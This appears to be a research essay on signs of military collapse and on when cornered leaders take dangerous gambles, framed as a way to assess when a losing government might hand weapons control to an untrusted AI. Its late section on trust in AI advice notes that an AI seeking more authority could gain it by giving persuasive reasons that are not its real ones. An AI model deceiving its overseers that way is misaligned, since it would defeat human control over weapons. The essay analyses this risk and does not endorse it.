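The table lists six signs that an army may be about to collapse. The timings are rough and come mainly from Afghanistan and Syria.

| Sign | How outsiders can measure it | When it tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| A patron withdraws | Agreements, budgets, and departures of troops and contractors | Months or years before a collapse |
| Soldiers go unpaid | Payroll records, interviews and complaints on social media | Months before |
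| The army loses supply routes | Satellite images, maps of who controls the roads, and reports of hunger | Weeks or months before |
| Soldiers desert | The gap between the payroll and the soldiers who report for duty | Often present for years, though a sudden rise may come only weeks before |
| Local commanders negotiate handovers | Posts and districts that change hands with little fighting | Months before in the countryside, days before in the cities |
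| Units surrender | Counts of prisoners, videos and captured equipment | In the last days or weeks |

Some of these signs are harder to measure than they look. The Afghan payroll included many soldiers who existed only on paper, so a unit could appear to have lost half its men when those men had never existed. The army had also suffered heavy desertion for years, which made it difficult to tell an ordinary bad month from the start of a collapse. A negotiated handover may look like good news at first, because a district where the garrison has made a deal reports few casualties.

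The timing of a retreat order is a poor guide to when a unit collapsed. The Dupuy Institute notes that the commander may only be recognising a collapse that happened hours earlier, or he may be withdrawing a unit that could have held for much longer.

A patron's withdrawal is often the earliest warning of collapse, but collapse doesn't always follow. When Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, American intelligence analysts expected Mohammad Najibullah's government to fall quickly. It lasted three more years with Soviet money, food and weapons, and fell in April 1992, a few months after that aid stopped. The flow of aid would have been a better indicator for forecasters than the presence of Soviet troops.

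### Afghanistan, Ukraine and Syria

Forecasts made at the time test these signs more fairly than accounts written afterwards. US officials gave the first four estimates below to reporters or legislators. The fifth is an assumption behind other governments' policies, and the last also comes from US officials.

| When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The Afghan government could fall six months after US forces left | It fell on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last US troops left |
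| 8 July 2021 | A complete Taliban takeover was highly unlikely | The Taliban took Kabul 38 days later |
| 11 August 2021 | The Taliban could take Kabul within 90 days | They took it in four |
| Early February 2022 | Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion | Kyiv held, and Russian forces left the area after about five weeks |
| 2023 to autumn 2024 | Bashar al-Assad had survived and would stay in power in Syria | His government fell on 8 December 2024 |
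| 7 December 2024 | Assad could fall within days | He fell the next day |

**Afghanistan.** President Biden made the July forecast himself, reassuring reporters at the White House while the Taliban were advancing across the country, according to Task & Purpose's *Why Afghanistan’s security forces collapsed*. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul nine days later. Biden admitted on 16 August that the Afghan military had collapsed, "sometimes without trying to fight," according to the same article.

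The 90-day estimate was the most seriously wrong, because by 11 August the collapse was plainly under way. An analyst who thought Kabul had an even chance of falling within 90 days, with the same risk every day, would have put the chance of its falling within four days at about 3%. The mistake was probably to treat the risk as steady. Each city that surrendered gave the soldiers in the next one another reason to surrender, so the daily risk must have risen very fast.

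The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US government's watchdog for its spending there, later investigated why the Afghan security forces collapsed. Its *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) puts US spending on those forces since 2002 at nearly $90 billion. Its earlier *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022) named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important factor. Responsible Statecraft's *Why the Afghan government collapsed after the US withdrawal* (2022) quotes that finding but argues that the report also shows how dependent on outside help the United States had made the Afghan army.

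Afghan soldiers in remote posts relied on the air force for food, ammunition and evacuation, and the air force relied on foreign contractors to repair its aircraft. An article published by the US Air Force's Air University quotes a finding that 60% of the Black Hawk helicopters were out of action within months, and that neither government had another plan for them. Soldiers in remote posts could see that no helicopter had come. Some had also gone months without pay, and the Taliban offered garrisons money or safe passage in return for giving up their posts. The Taliban made such deals in rural districts long before they reached the cities.

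So outsiders could see that the army was weak. The Intercept (2023) quotes a complaint that people had been warning the US military about these problems for years, and the Air University article calls the collapse a "foreseeable tragedy". But the same article says nobody foresaw how fast it would happen. Again, observers recognized the structural risk but did not predict the timing, even though the United States had paid for, trained and worked beside the army for almost 20 years.

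American officials also had a reason to keep their worst fears private, because a public forecast of collapse can help cause one. In a phone call that July, whose transcript Reuters later published, Biden told President Ashraf Ghani that he needed to project a better picture of the war, whether or not it was true. That was reasonable advice to the leader of a wavering army, but it made public statements by either government nearly useless as evidence of how the war was going.

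**Ukraine.** In early 2022 American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine. Russia had far more aircraft, armour and missiles, and Milley reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in three days. That March Scott Berrier, who led the Pentagon's intelligence agency, admitted to senators that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight. "That was a bad assessment," he said. Atran writes that Russia's assessment seems to have been no better.

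Most of the signs in the table above correctly suggested that Ukraine's army would not collapse. Ukraine was paying its soldiers, its foreign supporters were sending more weapons, and no wave of desertions or local deals had begun. Many Ukrainian troops in Crimea had surrendered or changed sides in 2014, which was a worrying precedent, but that was eight years earlier, and the army had since fought a long war in the Donbas. An analyst who gave more weight to recent battles, as Lehmann and Zhukov do, would have discounted Crimea heavily.

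These signs would not have predicted everything. The southern city of Kherson fell within a week of the invasion, which could have started a cascade but didn't. Ukraine's survival also depended on Russian mistakes that no measure of Ukrainian morale could have revealed, such as sending columns towards Kyiv without enough fuel or infantry.

The error also matters for forecasts of desperation. Russia, whose plan was failing, put its nuclear forces on higher alert within days of invading, while anyone who believed the 72-hour estimate would have been watching Kyiv for desperate choices.

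By 2024 most governments thought Assad had won Syria's civil war. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023, and Italy was sending an ambassador back to Damascus. The front lines had barely moved since 2020. A model that relied on recent fighting would have estimated a low risk that Assad's army would collapse.

On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the north-west. By 30 November they had taken most of Aleppo, a city the government had earlier spent more than four years winning back. Hama fell on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December. Many units abandoned their positions or went home, and about 2,000 soldiers crossed into Iraq on 7 December.

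Assad's army showed the early signs too. Many conscripts earned only a few tens of dollars a month. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had supplied some of Assad's best fighters. On 4 December, with Aleppo already lost, Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but his government fell four days later.

But the Syrian army had been weak for more than a decade and had come close to defeat in 2015, before Russia intervened. Low pay and poor morale therefore couldn't show when it would collapse. The important change in 2024 was that Assad's allies could no longer rescue him, and even that was uncertain until the rebels attacked and no rescue came.

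Patrons and pay together would have been a better guide than weapons and troop numbers in all three countries, pointing to collapse in Afghanistan and Syria and to resistance in Ukraine. But three famous cases can't establish a hit rate or precision. Many other governments have paid their soldiers badly and relied on distracted allies without falling, and investigators rarely study why those armies held.

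### How much time a leader has

The Taliban reached Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital, and Syria's rebels reached Damascus 11 days after their offensive began. The surrenders and urban handovers that would have made an analyst confident of collapse happened within those periods. If collecting and checking the reports took three days, and persuading a minister to act on them took two more, about half the time would have passed.

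The leader may not know much sooner, because his officers may hide bad news from him. If desperation begins only when he realizes he is losing, it might last a few days or hours.

That is enough time to flee by air, as both Ghani and Assad did, but probably too little to enlist an untrusted AI from scratch. Someone would have to obtain the system, connect it to weapons or networks, give it permissions and persuade the people who run those networks to cooperate. Those people are making the same calculation as the soldiers. A technician who expects the government to fall within days has little reason to help it take a final risk, and may already have left. An AI in command of an army would also be of little use if the army had dissolved.

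The situation is very different if the government has already connected the system. Suppose an air force has used an AI for two years to plan its missions, under rules that require an officer to approve every strike. Removing that requirement might take one order and a few minutes. A desperate government would then need almost no preparation, and outsiders would not have time to prevent the decision even if they were counting surrenders.

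Some defeats are slower. Germany's leaders could see for months in 1944 that they were losing, and a leader in a slow defeat today would have time to find and install an AI system. Early signs, such as a departing patron or unpaid troops, could help identify such a leader, but they would also flag many leaders who never face collapse. For sudden collapses, outsiders would need to know beforehand which fragile governments had connected an AI to their forces, and how many people would have to agree before it could act alone.

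## Case histories: what cornered governments and factions did

No one has reported a government handing control of its forces to an untrusted AI to escape defeat. The closest evidence comes from leaders who had another dangerous way out of a bad position, such as a weapon that might bring a stronger enemy into the war, or an ally with hostile aims. Some took it, and others retreated or held on.

### Germany's submarine campaign, 1917

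By late 1916 Germany had enough submarines to attack merchant ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. It had held back mainly because such attacks might bring the United States into the war. On 22 December Holtzendorff, the head of its admiralty staff, sent Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg a top-secret argument for taking that risk. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916), he promised that the campaign would force Britain to sue for peace in five months.

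He reckoned that ships totalling about 10.75 million tons kept Britain supplied. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. Fear would keep away at least two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, which is another 1.2 million. Britain would therefore lose 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the total. (The English translation has traffic falling *to* 39%, but this seems to be a slip, because Holtzendorff goes on to describe a Britain with about three-fifths of its traffic left.)

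Germany could have continued its safer campaign under the existing rules, in which submarines were sinking about 400,000 tons a month. Over five months, that would reduce Britain's traffic by about 18%, and Holtzendorff was sure David Lloyd George's government would not make peace over that. He also thought only an unrestricted campaign would cause panic, and he wanted Germany to announce it only as it began, so that Britain and the neutral countries had no time to negotiate. Germany told Washington on 31 January 1917 that the unrestricted campaign would start the next day.

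Germany was in serious trouble but not close to defeat. The Allied blockade was causing hunger at home, and the Allies rejected a German peace offer that December, but German armies held Belgium, part of northern France and much of eastern Europe, and had just taken Bucharest. Holtzendorff warned that unless the war was decided before autumn 1917, it would end in the exhaustion of all sides, "and thus disastrously for us". In the same memorandum he argued that Germany's position had fundamentally improved since autumn 1916, because bad harvests around the world had made Britain easier to starve, and that he did not expect another such chance.

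German leaders had considered the gamble several times before. They tried harsher campaigns in 1915 and in the spring of 1916 but drew back each time under American pressure. Cheshire Roll's *Germany's submarine campaign 1917* traces the 600,000-ton target to a February 1916 study by Richard Fuss. Holtzendorff pressed again for an unrestricted campaign that August, but the government again held back.

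Germany had waited partly because it might have needed troops to guard its borders with Denmark and the Netherlands if the submarine campaign drove them into the war. Holtzendorff ended his memorandum by asking Hindenburg whether the military situation now allowed the campaign, especially with regard to the neutral countries. Romania's defeat had made it easier to spare the troops. The gamble became possible partly because Germany was doing better on land, so an analyst waiting for its armies to weaken would have been watching for the wrong sign.

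The leadership was divided. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises research by the historian Dirk Steffen, who found that Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, eventually persuaded the Kaiser. They met him at Pless on 9 January 1917, where the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up his opposition.

According to a 1918 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, supporters of an earlier memorandum put three questions to ten experts in finance, commerce, mining and agriculture, including how far Germany's internal situation demanded "the use of this drastic weapon". In February 1916, all ten replied that Britain would have to sue for peace in about six months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who collected the answers were trying to strengthen a case they had already made.

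The most easily calculated part of the forecast was roughly right. Submarines sank more than 3 million tons of shipping in the first five months. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* quotes a description of the danger of an Allied collapse in 1918 as "black and imminent". But Britain put its merchant ships into convoys, rationed food and kept fighting. The United States declared war in April 1917. Holtzendorff had argued that a shortage of ships would keep American troops from crossing in considerable numbers, but about two million were in France when the war ended.

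Overconfidence explains this decision about as well as desperation does. Goemans explains it by what Germany's leaders expected to suffer after a defeat, and Holtzendorff's claim that "no other choice remains to us" fits that. But Holtzendorff also called war with America a very serious matter, and he argued that American help would come too late to save Britain, not that Germany had nothing left to lose. *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader* (2026) describes many of Germany's leaders as thinking that the navy's estimates made American entry irrelevant. In the formula for a leader's choice, they had put p, the chance of winning, close to 1, and a leader who believes that will gamble even if he is fairly secure. Desperation and overconfidence may also have worked together, since frightened leaders have a reason to believe an admiral who promises victory.

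### Lenin's journey through Germany

Germany took a different kind of risk in the spring of 1917. A revolution had toppled Tsar Nicholas II in March, but Russia's new government stayed in the war. Vladimir Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, was living in exile in Zurich. He wanted Russia to stop fighting, but he also wanted revolution across Europe, including in Germany.

German officials knew this and helped him anyway. Their envoy in Copenhagen, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, had urged Berlin to back Russia's extremists to create as much chaos there as possible. Fritz Platten, a Swiss socialist, negotiated terms for the Russian exiles' return with the German legation in Bern. Lenin and about 30 companions left Zurich on 9 April, 25 days after the tsar abdicated. They crossed Germany by train, had very little contact with Germans, and reached Petrograd, the Russian capital, a week later.

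For a year the bargain seemed to work for Germany. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, and in March 1918 they signed a peace treaty that gave up huge territories. Germany moved many divisions to the western front for a last offensive, which failed. Meanwhile, the Soviet embassy in Berlin was giving money to German revolutionaries. Germany expelled the ambassador in early November 1918, a few days before a revolution brought down the Kaiser, and the Bolsheviks then cancelled the treaty.

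Soviet money was at most a minor cause of the German revolution of 1918. Germany had lost the war, its people were hungry, and its sailors had mutinied. So the German government didn't fall because it had let Lenin through, although he would gladly have brought it down.

The case resembles the enlistment of an untrusted AI in some respects. Lenin was useful to Germany because he could act without German instructions, and for the same reason Germany had little control over him once he crossed the border. German officials cared about what he would do to Russia in the next few months and put off dealing with later problems. But they understood his aims quite well, because he had been publishing them for years, whereas the user of an untrusted AI may have no idea what its goals are.

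Germany also risked much less than a general who gives an AI control of weapons. It provided a train and later some money (historians disagree about the amount and its effect), but gave Lenin no authority over German troops. A fairly secure government might have made the same bargain, since desperation may not be necessary when helping a hostile ally takes few resources and the danger seems distant.

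### Russia, autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces drove the Russians out of most of the Kharkiv region and threatened to trap a large force around Kherson, in the south. On 21 September Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists and warned that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory. Talmadge (2022), in *Why Russia's mobilization may lower the risk of nuclear war*, argued the same day that the call-up meant Putin still had conventional options, and that if he were truly desperate he might have turned to smaller nuclear weapons instead.

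American officials were more worried than they admitted. On 6 October President Biden told donors in New York that the world faced its first direct threat of nuclear use since the Cuban missile crisis. On 2 November CNN and the New York Times reported that senior Russian officials had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and usually a smaller yield than those meant to destroy cities. American officials disagreed about what those discussions meant (Bugos 2022, *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*).

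The public learned of a 50% estimate only in March 2024. Hennigan (2024) seems to have reported it first, in a New York Times opinion article of 7 March. Within days, Sanger (2024) gave a similar figure in *Biden’s Armageddon Moment* and attributed it to the CIA. Sciutto described the same scare for CNN in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, without giving a percentage. That October, Bob Woodward published his own account in a book, *War*, which the Associated Press summarises in *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. Perkovich (2026) restated the estimate in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*. These accounts differ on what would have had to happen first.

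| Account | Date | Condition | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennigan | March 2024 | Ukraine breaks through and advances on Crimea | 50% |
| Sanger | March 2024 | Ukraine destroys the Russian lines and looks likely to try to retake Crimea | 50% or even higher |
| Woodward | October 2024 | Ukraine surrounds 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson | 50%, up from 5–10% |
| Perkovich | 2026 | Russian lines fail dramatically, leaving control of Crimea in doubt | Up to 50% |

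The accounts may also share sources, so their agreement on the figure is weaker confirmation than it looks. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said publicly in September 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, according to NBC Bay Area, but he did not give a percentage in those remarks. An unnamed official confirmed to the Associated Press that intelligence reports had pointed to a growing danger, but the 50% figure in that article comes from Woodward.

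All four versions give the chance of nuclear use *if* Russia suffered a particular disaster, which is very different from the overall chance. Suppose analysts gave Russian lines in the south a 20% chance of collapsing, and put the chance of nuclear use at 50% after a collapse and 1% otherwise. The overall chance would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11%. A newspaper reader who remembered only "50%" would overestimate the danger almost fivefold. The jump from 5–10% to 50% in Woodward's account may partly come from comparing an overall chance with a conditional one.

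The estimate drew on intercepted conversations as well as battlefield signs. According to Sanger, American intelligence had picked up frequent discussion of nuclear weapons within the Russian military, some of it involving the units that would have moved them. One of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of detonating one. The Americans saw no weapons being moved, but one official told Sciutto that they might have missed preparations for a strike with one or two small ones. Sanger adds that nobody knew how to judge the estimate's accuracy, because so much depended on emotion and accident.

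The Biden administration acted on it anyway. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart on 21 October to warn against using nuclear weapons. Two days later the Russian minister told several NATO governments that Ukraine might set off a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Americans feared this was an excuse for a Russian nuclear strike. They asked China and India to press Putin, and sent medical supplies and radiation equipment to the region. Hennigan reports that Ukraine prepared nearly 200 hospitals for a nuclear attack. Most of these measures took little effort relative to the harm they might have prevented or reduced, so they would have been sensible even if a strike had been much less likely.

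Russia then withdrew from the city of Kherson in November, as *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* records, and got most of its troops across the Dnipro river before Ukraine could trap them. Putin left his defence minister and a general to announce the decision on television. The retreat was humiliating, but Putin survived and stayed in office.

Events therefore never tested the estimate. It was conditional on the Russian lines collapsing, which didn't happen, so the absence of a nuclear strike is compatible with 50%, 5% or 95%. Even a collapse without a strike would have settled little. Suppose someone had previously thought 50% and 10% equally likely to be the right estimate. The absence of a strike would have had a 50% chance under the first and a 90% chance under the second, so that person should afterwards put the chance that 10% was right at 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%,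 and the chance that 50% was right at 36%.

It is also unclear whether the American warnings made a difference. An official told Sciutto that Chinese and Indian pressure may have helped, but added, "I can't demonstrate this positively". Burns warned the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in mid-November, after Russian troops had left Kherson, so that meeting can't explain the retreat. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviews the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concludes that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain Russia's restraint to some degree. According to a notice of *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026), the crisis has had little serious scholarly study.

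Counting Putin's threats would have been a much worse way to forecast his behaviour. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, none of which was followed by nuclear use. Perkovich considers only the one in September and October 2022 serious.

Perkovich proposes a stricter test. For statements, he asks whether they come from the leader who can order a launch, whether they include a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether it would have to act at once. For physical steps, he asks whether they are secret, rare and hard to detect, whether they involve nuclear weapons, and whether they look more like preparation for an attack than protection of the weapons. He rates the autumn of 2022 as urgent by this test. But he acknowledges that no details of Russia's physical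 preparations are public, so his chart for the episode assumes them for illustration. The chart shows how the test works, but it can't independently confirm that the danger was real.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with chemical weapons in the 1980s, so coalition commanders preparing to drive its army out of Kuwait in 1991 expected to face them too. American soldiers carried protective suits, and about 150,000 of them received an anthrax vaccine. Iraq had plenty of chemical weapons but did not use them against the coalition, even as it lost the ground war in 100 hours. UN inspectors later learned that it had also filled 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

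The usual explanation is that the United States deterred Saddam Hussein. In Geneva on 9 January, Secretary of State James Baker showed Iraq's foreign minister a letter in which President Bush threatened the strongest possible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. But Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, so the threat failed to protect the oil fields. It may still have deterred chemical attacks if Saddam thought the Americans would avenge a gas attack with nuclear weapons but were unlikely to do so over burning oil.

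Saddam also had less to gain from gas than in the 1980s. The coalition's troops had protective equipment, moved fast and had wrecked much of Iraq's ability to deliver such weapons. Above all, they did not march on Baghdad. Losing Kuwait was a disaster for Saddam's army, but it left him in power, and a chemical attack might have persuaded the coalition to remove him. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that missile commanders had authority to fire the biological warheads if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad. If that is true, Saddam was saving them for a worse emergency than the loss of Kuwait.

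Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons against the foreign army he fought in the Gulf War in February 1991. Within days of the ceasefire, he faced a rebellion that took control of most of Iraq's provinces. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Iraqi rebels near Karbala that March.

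This fits the idea that a leader's personal danger matters more than military defeat. The rebels would probably have killed Saddam, while the coalition had left him alone. But unlike the coalition, the rebels also had no protective suits and no means of retaliating, and either difference could explain his choice. An analyst who had watched only the fighting in Kuwait would have expected the gamble too early, and against the coalition instead of the rebels.

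### Iran, March 2026

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel tested how well American analysts could judge a government's strength. In February, shortly before the war began, the National Intelligence Council concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a longer campaign was likely to bring down the Iranian government, even if they killed its current leaders, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026).

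The strikes began on 28 February and killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. On 11 March, after nearly two weeks of bombing, the Reuters journalists Banco and Landay reported that American intelligence still saw no risk of the government collapsing soon. They cited three unnamed sources, one of whom described a "multitude" of reports with consistent findings. Dozens of senior officials were dead, but interim leaders and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, controlled the country. Senior clerics had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

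Some evidence went against the forecast. Abdullah Mohtadi, the leader of an Iranian Kurdish party, told Reuters that the Guards and other forces had abandoned bases in Kurdish areas for fear of air strikes. He wanted American support for an uprising, so he had a reason to stress the government's weakness, and American analysts doubted that the Kurdish groups had enough fighters and weapons. The forecast held for at least the next few months. Later headlines from Iran International's *EU looking at ways to help Iranians bypass internet restrictions* (2026) mention an 88-day internet blackout and a dispute with the United States over frozen Iranian money.

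A government can be secure while the people who run it are in great danger. A general in Tehran that March could reasonably have thought that he might die within days and that the Islamic Republic would outlive him. A forecast of the regime's collapse would not have accounted for the danger to him.

But that danger would not necessarily have made him gamble. A 10% chance of dying in an air strike whatever he did would lower the value of every option by a similar amount and leave his ranking of them much the same. The danger would push him towards a gamble only if winning would stop the strikes. If a settlement would stop them too, the danger might equally push him to settle.

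Iran threatened to widen the war. On 18 March, the commander of the Guards' navy warned that oil facilities linked to the United States would come under "powerful fire", according to Iran International. NATO countries were discussing how to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to trade. An American threat assessment found that the war had almost certainly reduced Iran's power abroad, though it still had advanced missiles, drones and armed allies in the region.

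Attacking oil facilities was risky for Iran because it could have brought neighbouring countries into the war. It wasn't necessarily desperate, because rising oil prices were already putting political pressure on President Trump to end the war, and leaders who expect to survive can threaten escalation to get better terms. Building a nuclear weapon would have been far riskier. Hennigan had written in 2024 that Iran had enough enriched uranium for several weapons, but by March 2026 its nuclear sites were under attack, and outsiders could not tell whether its new leaders were considering building one.

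### Niger, August 2026

Niger's junta took its main risk, relying on Russian troops, long before it needed rescuing. General Abdourahamane Tiani seized power in 2023 with the presidential guard, which he commanded. His government then told French and American troops to leave and brought in Russian ones, who were already there when soldiers mutinied in the capital on 29 August 2026. The mutiny is too ambiguous to be a clean test of coup forecasts.

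Ehigiator (2026), in *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace*, cites an anonymous diplomatic source who told the news agency AFP that the presidential guard had retaken an airbase "with the help of the Russians" but didn't explain what the Russians had done. The guard had also driven the mutineers back from the palace, and an African diplomat in the city thought the guard was still loyal to Tiani. Tiani might have survived without foreign help.

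Tiani's reliance on foreign soldiers is somewhat like relying on an untrusted AI, because the soldiers obey another government and know the capital's bases and defences. A similar arrangement went wrong for Russia in June 2023, when the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for it in Ukraine and Africa, seized a military headquarters and sent a column towards Moscow. But the Russians in Niger had an obvious interest in protecting a friendly government, so Tiani had better reason to trust them than Germany had to trust Lenin.

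The timing is more useful to a forecaster than the comparison of motives. The heavy gunfire lasted only hours, too short to find a foreign protector and bring in its troops. Tiani could call on the Russians because he had made agreements with them years earlier, when he faced no immediate threat of this kind. An outsider who wanted to prevent that dependence would have had to act then.

### Gambles taken, refused and forgotten

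| Case | Actor's position | Forecast at the time | Gamble available | What the leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, January 1917 | Stalemate and hunger, but no imminent defeat | The navy promised victory in five months | Unrestricted submarine warfare | Took it, after refusing or abandoning it several times |
| Germany, April 1917 | The same, with America now at war | An envoy hoped for chaos in Russia | Helping a hostile revolutionary | Took it |
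| Russia, autumn 2022 | Retreating on two fronts | About 50% if its southern lines collapsed | A tactical nuclear strike | Withdrew from Kherson |
| Iraq, February 1991 | Routed in Kuwait | Commanders prepared for chemical attack | Chemical weapons against the coalition | Held them back |
| Iran, March 2026 | Many leaders dead, but the state intact | No collapse any time soon | A wider war over oil | Threatened it |
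| Niger, August 2026 | Under attack in its own capital for several hours | No known public forecast | Relying on foreign troops | Used troops who were already there |

An analyst who used losses alone to rank how likely these governments were to take a desperate gamble would have got the order wrong. Iraq's army was in ruins when Saddam chose not to use chemical weapons against the coalition, while Germany began its submarine campaign about 21 months before it surrendered. Saddam and Putin could both give up territory and keep power. Germany's leaders had just seen the Allies reject their peace offer, and their navy had told them that the campaign could hardly fail. The analyst would have learned more by asking whether the leaders could accept a retreat and what their own experts were promising than by counting their defeats.

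But six episodes can't show how often cornered leaders gamble, especially since people remember dramatic gambles better than refusals. Suppose that 100 cornered leaders had a dangerous option and ten took it. If books describe nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 who refused, a reader who collected all 18 cases would conclude that half of cornered leaders gamble, although the true figure is 10%.

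The choice of starting point also affects what a single case shows. Most accounts of Germany's submarine campaign begin with Holtzendorff's memorandum and the meeting at Pless. An analyst who started in 1915 would find that the government abandoned or refused the same gamble at least three times before committing to it in January 1917. If each of those decisions counts separately, Germany is mainly an example of restraint until then.

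Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Russia's restraint in 2022 is famous because the weapon was nuclear and American officials talked to journalists. Many less frightening gambles may have gone ahead without anyone recording them as gambles, particularly if they succeeded, because a leader who wins after taking a foolish risk usually gets credit for boldness.

A better study would choose its leaders before looking at what they did. Prorok's random sample of civil wars is a model for this, because it included leaders whether or not they did anything memorable. The harder task would be to find out which dangerous options each leader had, and which ones he discussed and rejected. Historians know about Germany's hesitation in 1916 because they can read its leaders' letters and minutes, but the Russian records that would explain the retreat from Kherson are still secret.

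## Experiments and arguments about turning to an untrusted AI

None of the gambles in these histories involved an AI, so the evidence about how a losing leader would treat one is indirect. Psychologists have studied how people choose when every option is bad, and political scientists have studied whether soldiers and civilians follow an AI's advice. There is also an argument from older wars in which one side brought in a powerful outsider and lost control of him.

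### A certain loss or a gamble

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the answers that students and academics had given to imaginary choices. In one, people could accept a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds or take an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000, although the gamble was worth more on average.

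Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced nearly all the original results, though some effects were weaker. Leaders usually decide with a few advisers, but that may not do much to limit risk-taking. In three experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022, groups were as prone as individuals to take risks when facing losses.

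A leader with nothing left to lose would gamble even without this bias. The experiments suggest that some leaders with something left to lose might gamble too, because a settlement feels like a certain loss. Whether it feels that way depends on what they compare it with. A rebel commander offered half a province will see a loss if he still thinks of the whole province as his, but a gain if he has already given it up.

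But people who gambled in Kahneman and Tversky's question risked losing only a third more than the certain loss, and they knew the odds. An untrusted AI could do far more damage than a defeat, and nobody could tell the leader how likely that was. In another of their questions, 83% of people accepted a certain loss of 5 pounds to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. So people facing losses don't always prefer the gamble, and a leader's choice may depend on whether he sees an AI catastrophe or defeat as the remote possibility.

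### Following an AI's advice

People who work with an AI can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described that source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

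People changed their answers 23% of the time. They followed a human adviser more often than an AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still being tested. A ruler whose generals keep failing him might also choose an unproven AI over an unproven colonel.

People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on its advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People also relied on the AI more when they had done badly in practice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. A leader who is losing a war has also had plenty of evidence that his judgement is poor, but he may blame his generals instead.

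These differences are only a few percentage points, and the participants were members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were harder to mislead than the civilians. When the AI's advice was wrong, they switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.) The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Their training may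 explain this, but the experiment can't show that it does, because students who choose West Point may already differ from others.

The paper's evidence of algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the answer a person had already given. The advice should have been right in about half of the 516 cadet rounds. If the cadets had rejected correct advice 229 times, they would have turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft on their own.

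*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion, from two experiments in Israel in which 2,015 military personnel used a close copy of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants were reluctant to follow the AI, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. They became less reluctant when the system explained its recommendations. An AI seeking more authority might therefore gain it by giving convincing reasons, even if they weren't its real ones.

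The Australian Army Research Centre published a similar finding from a project that recorded what people did in realistic simulations. The results suggested that people may not give any weight to an AI's output, although researchers usually assume that they will give it some.

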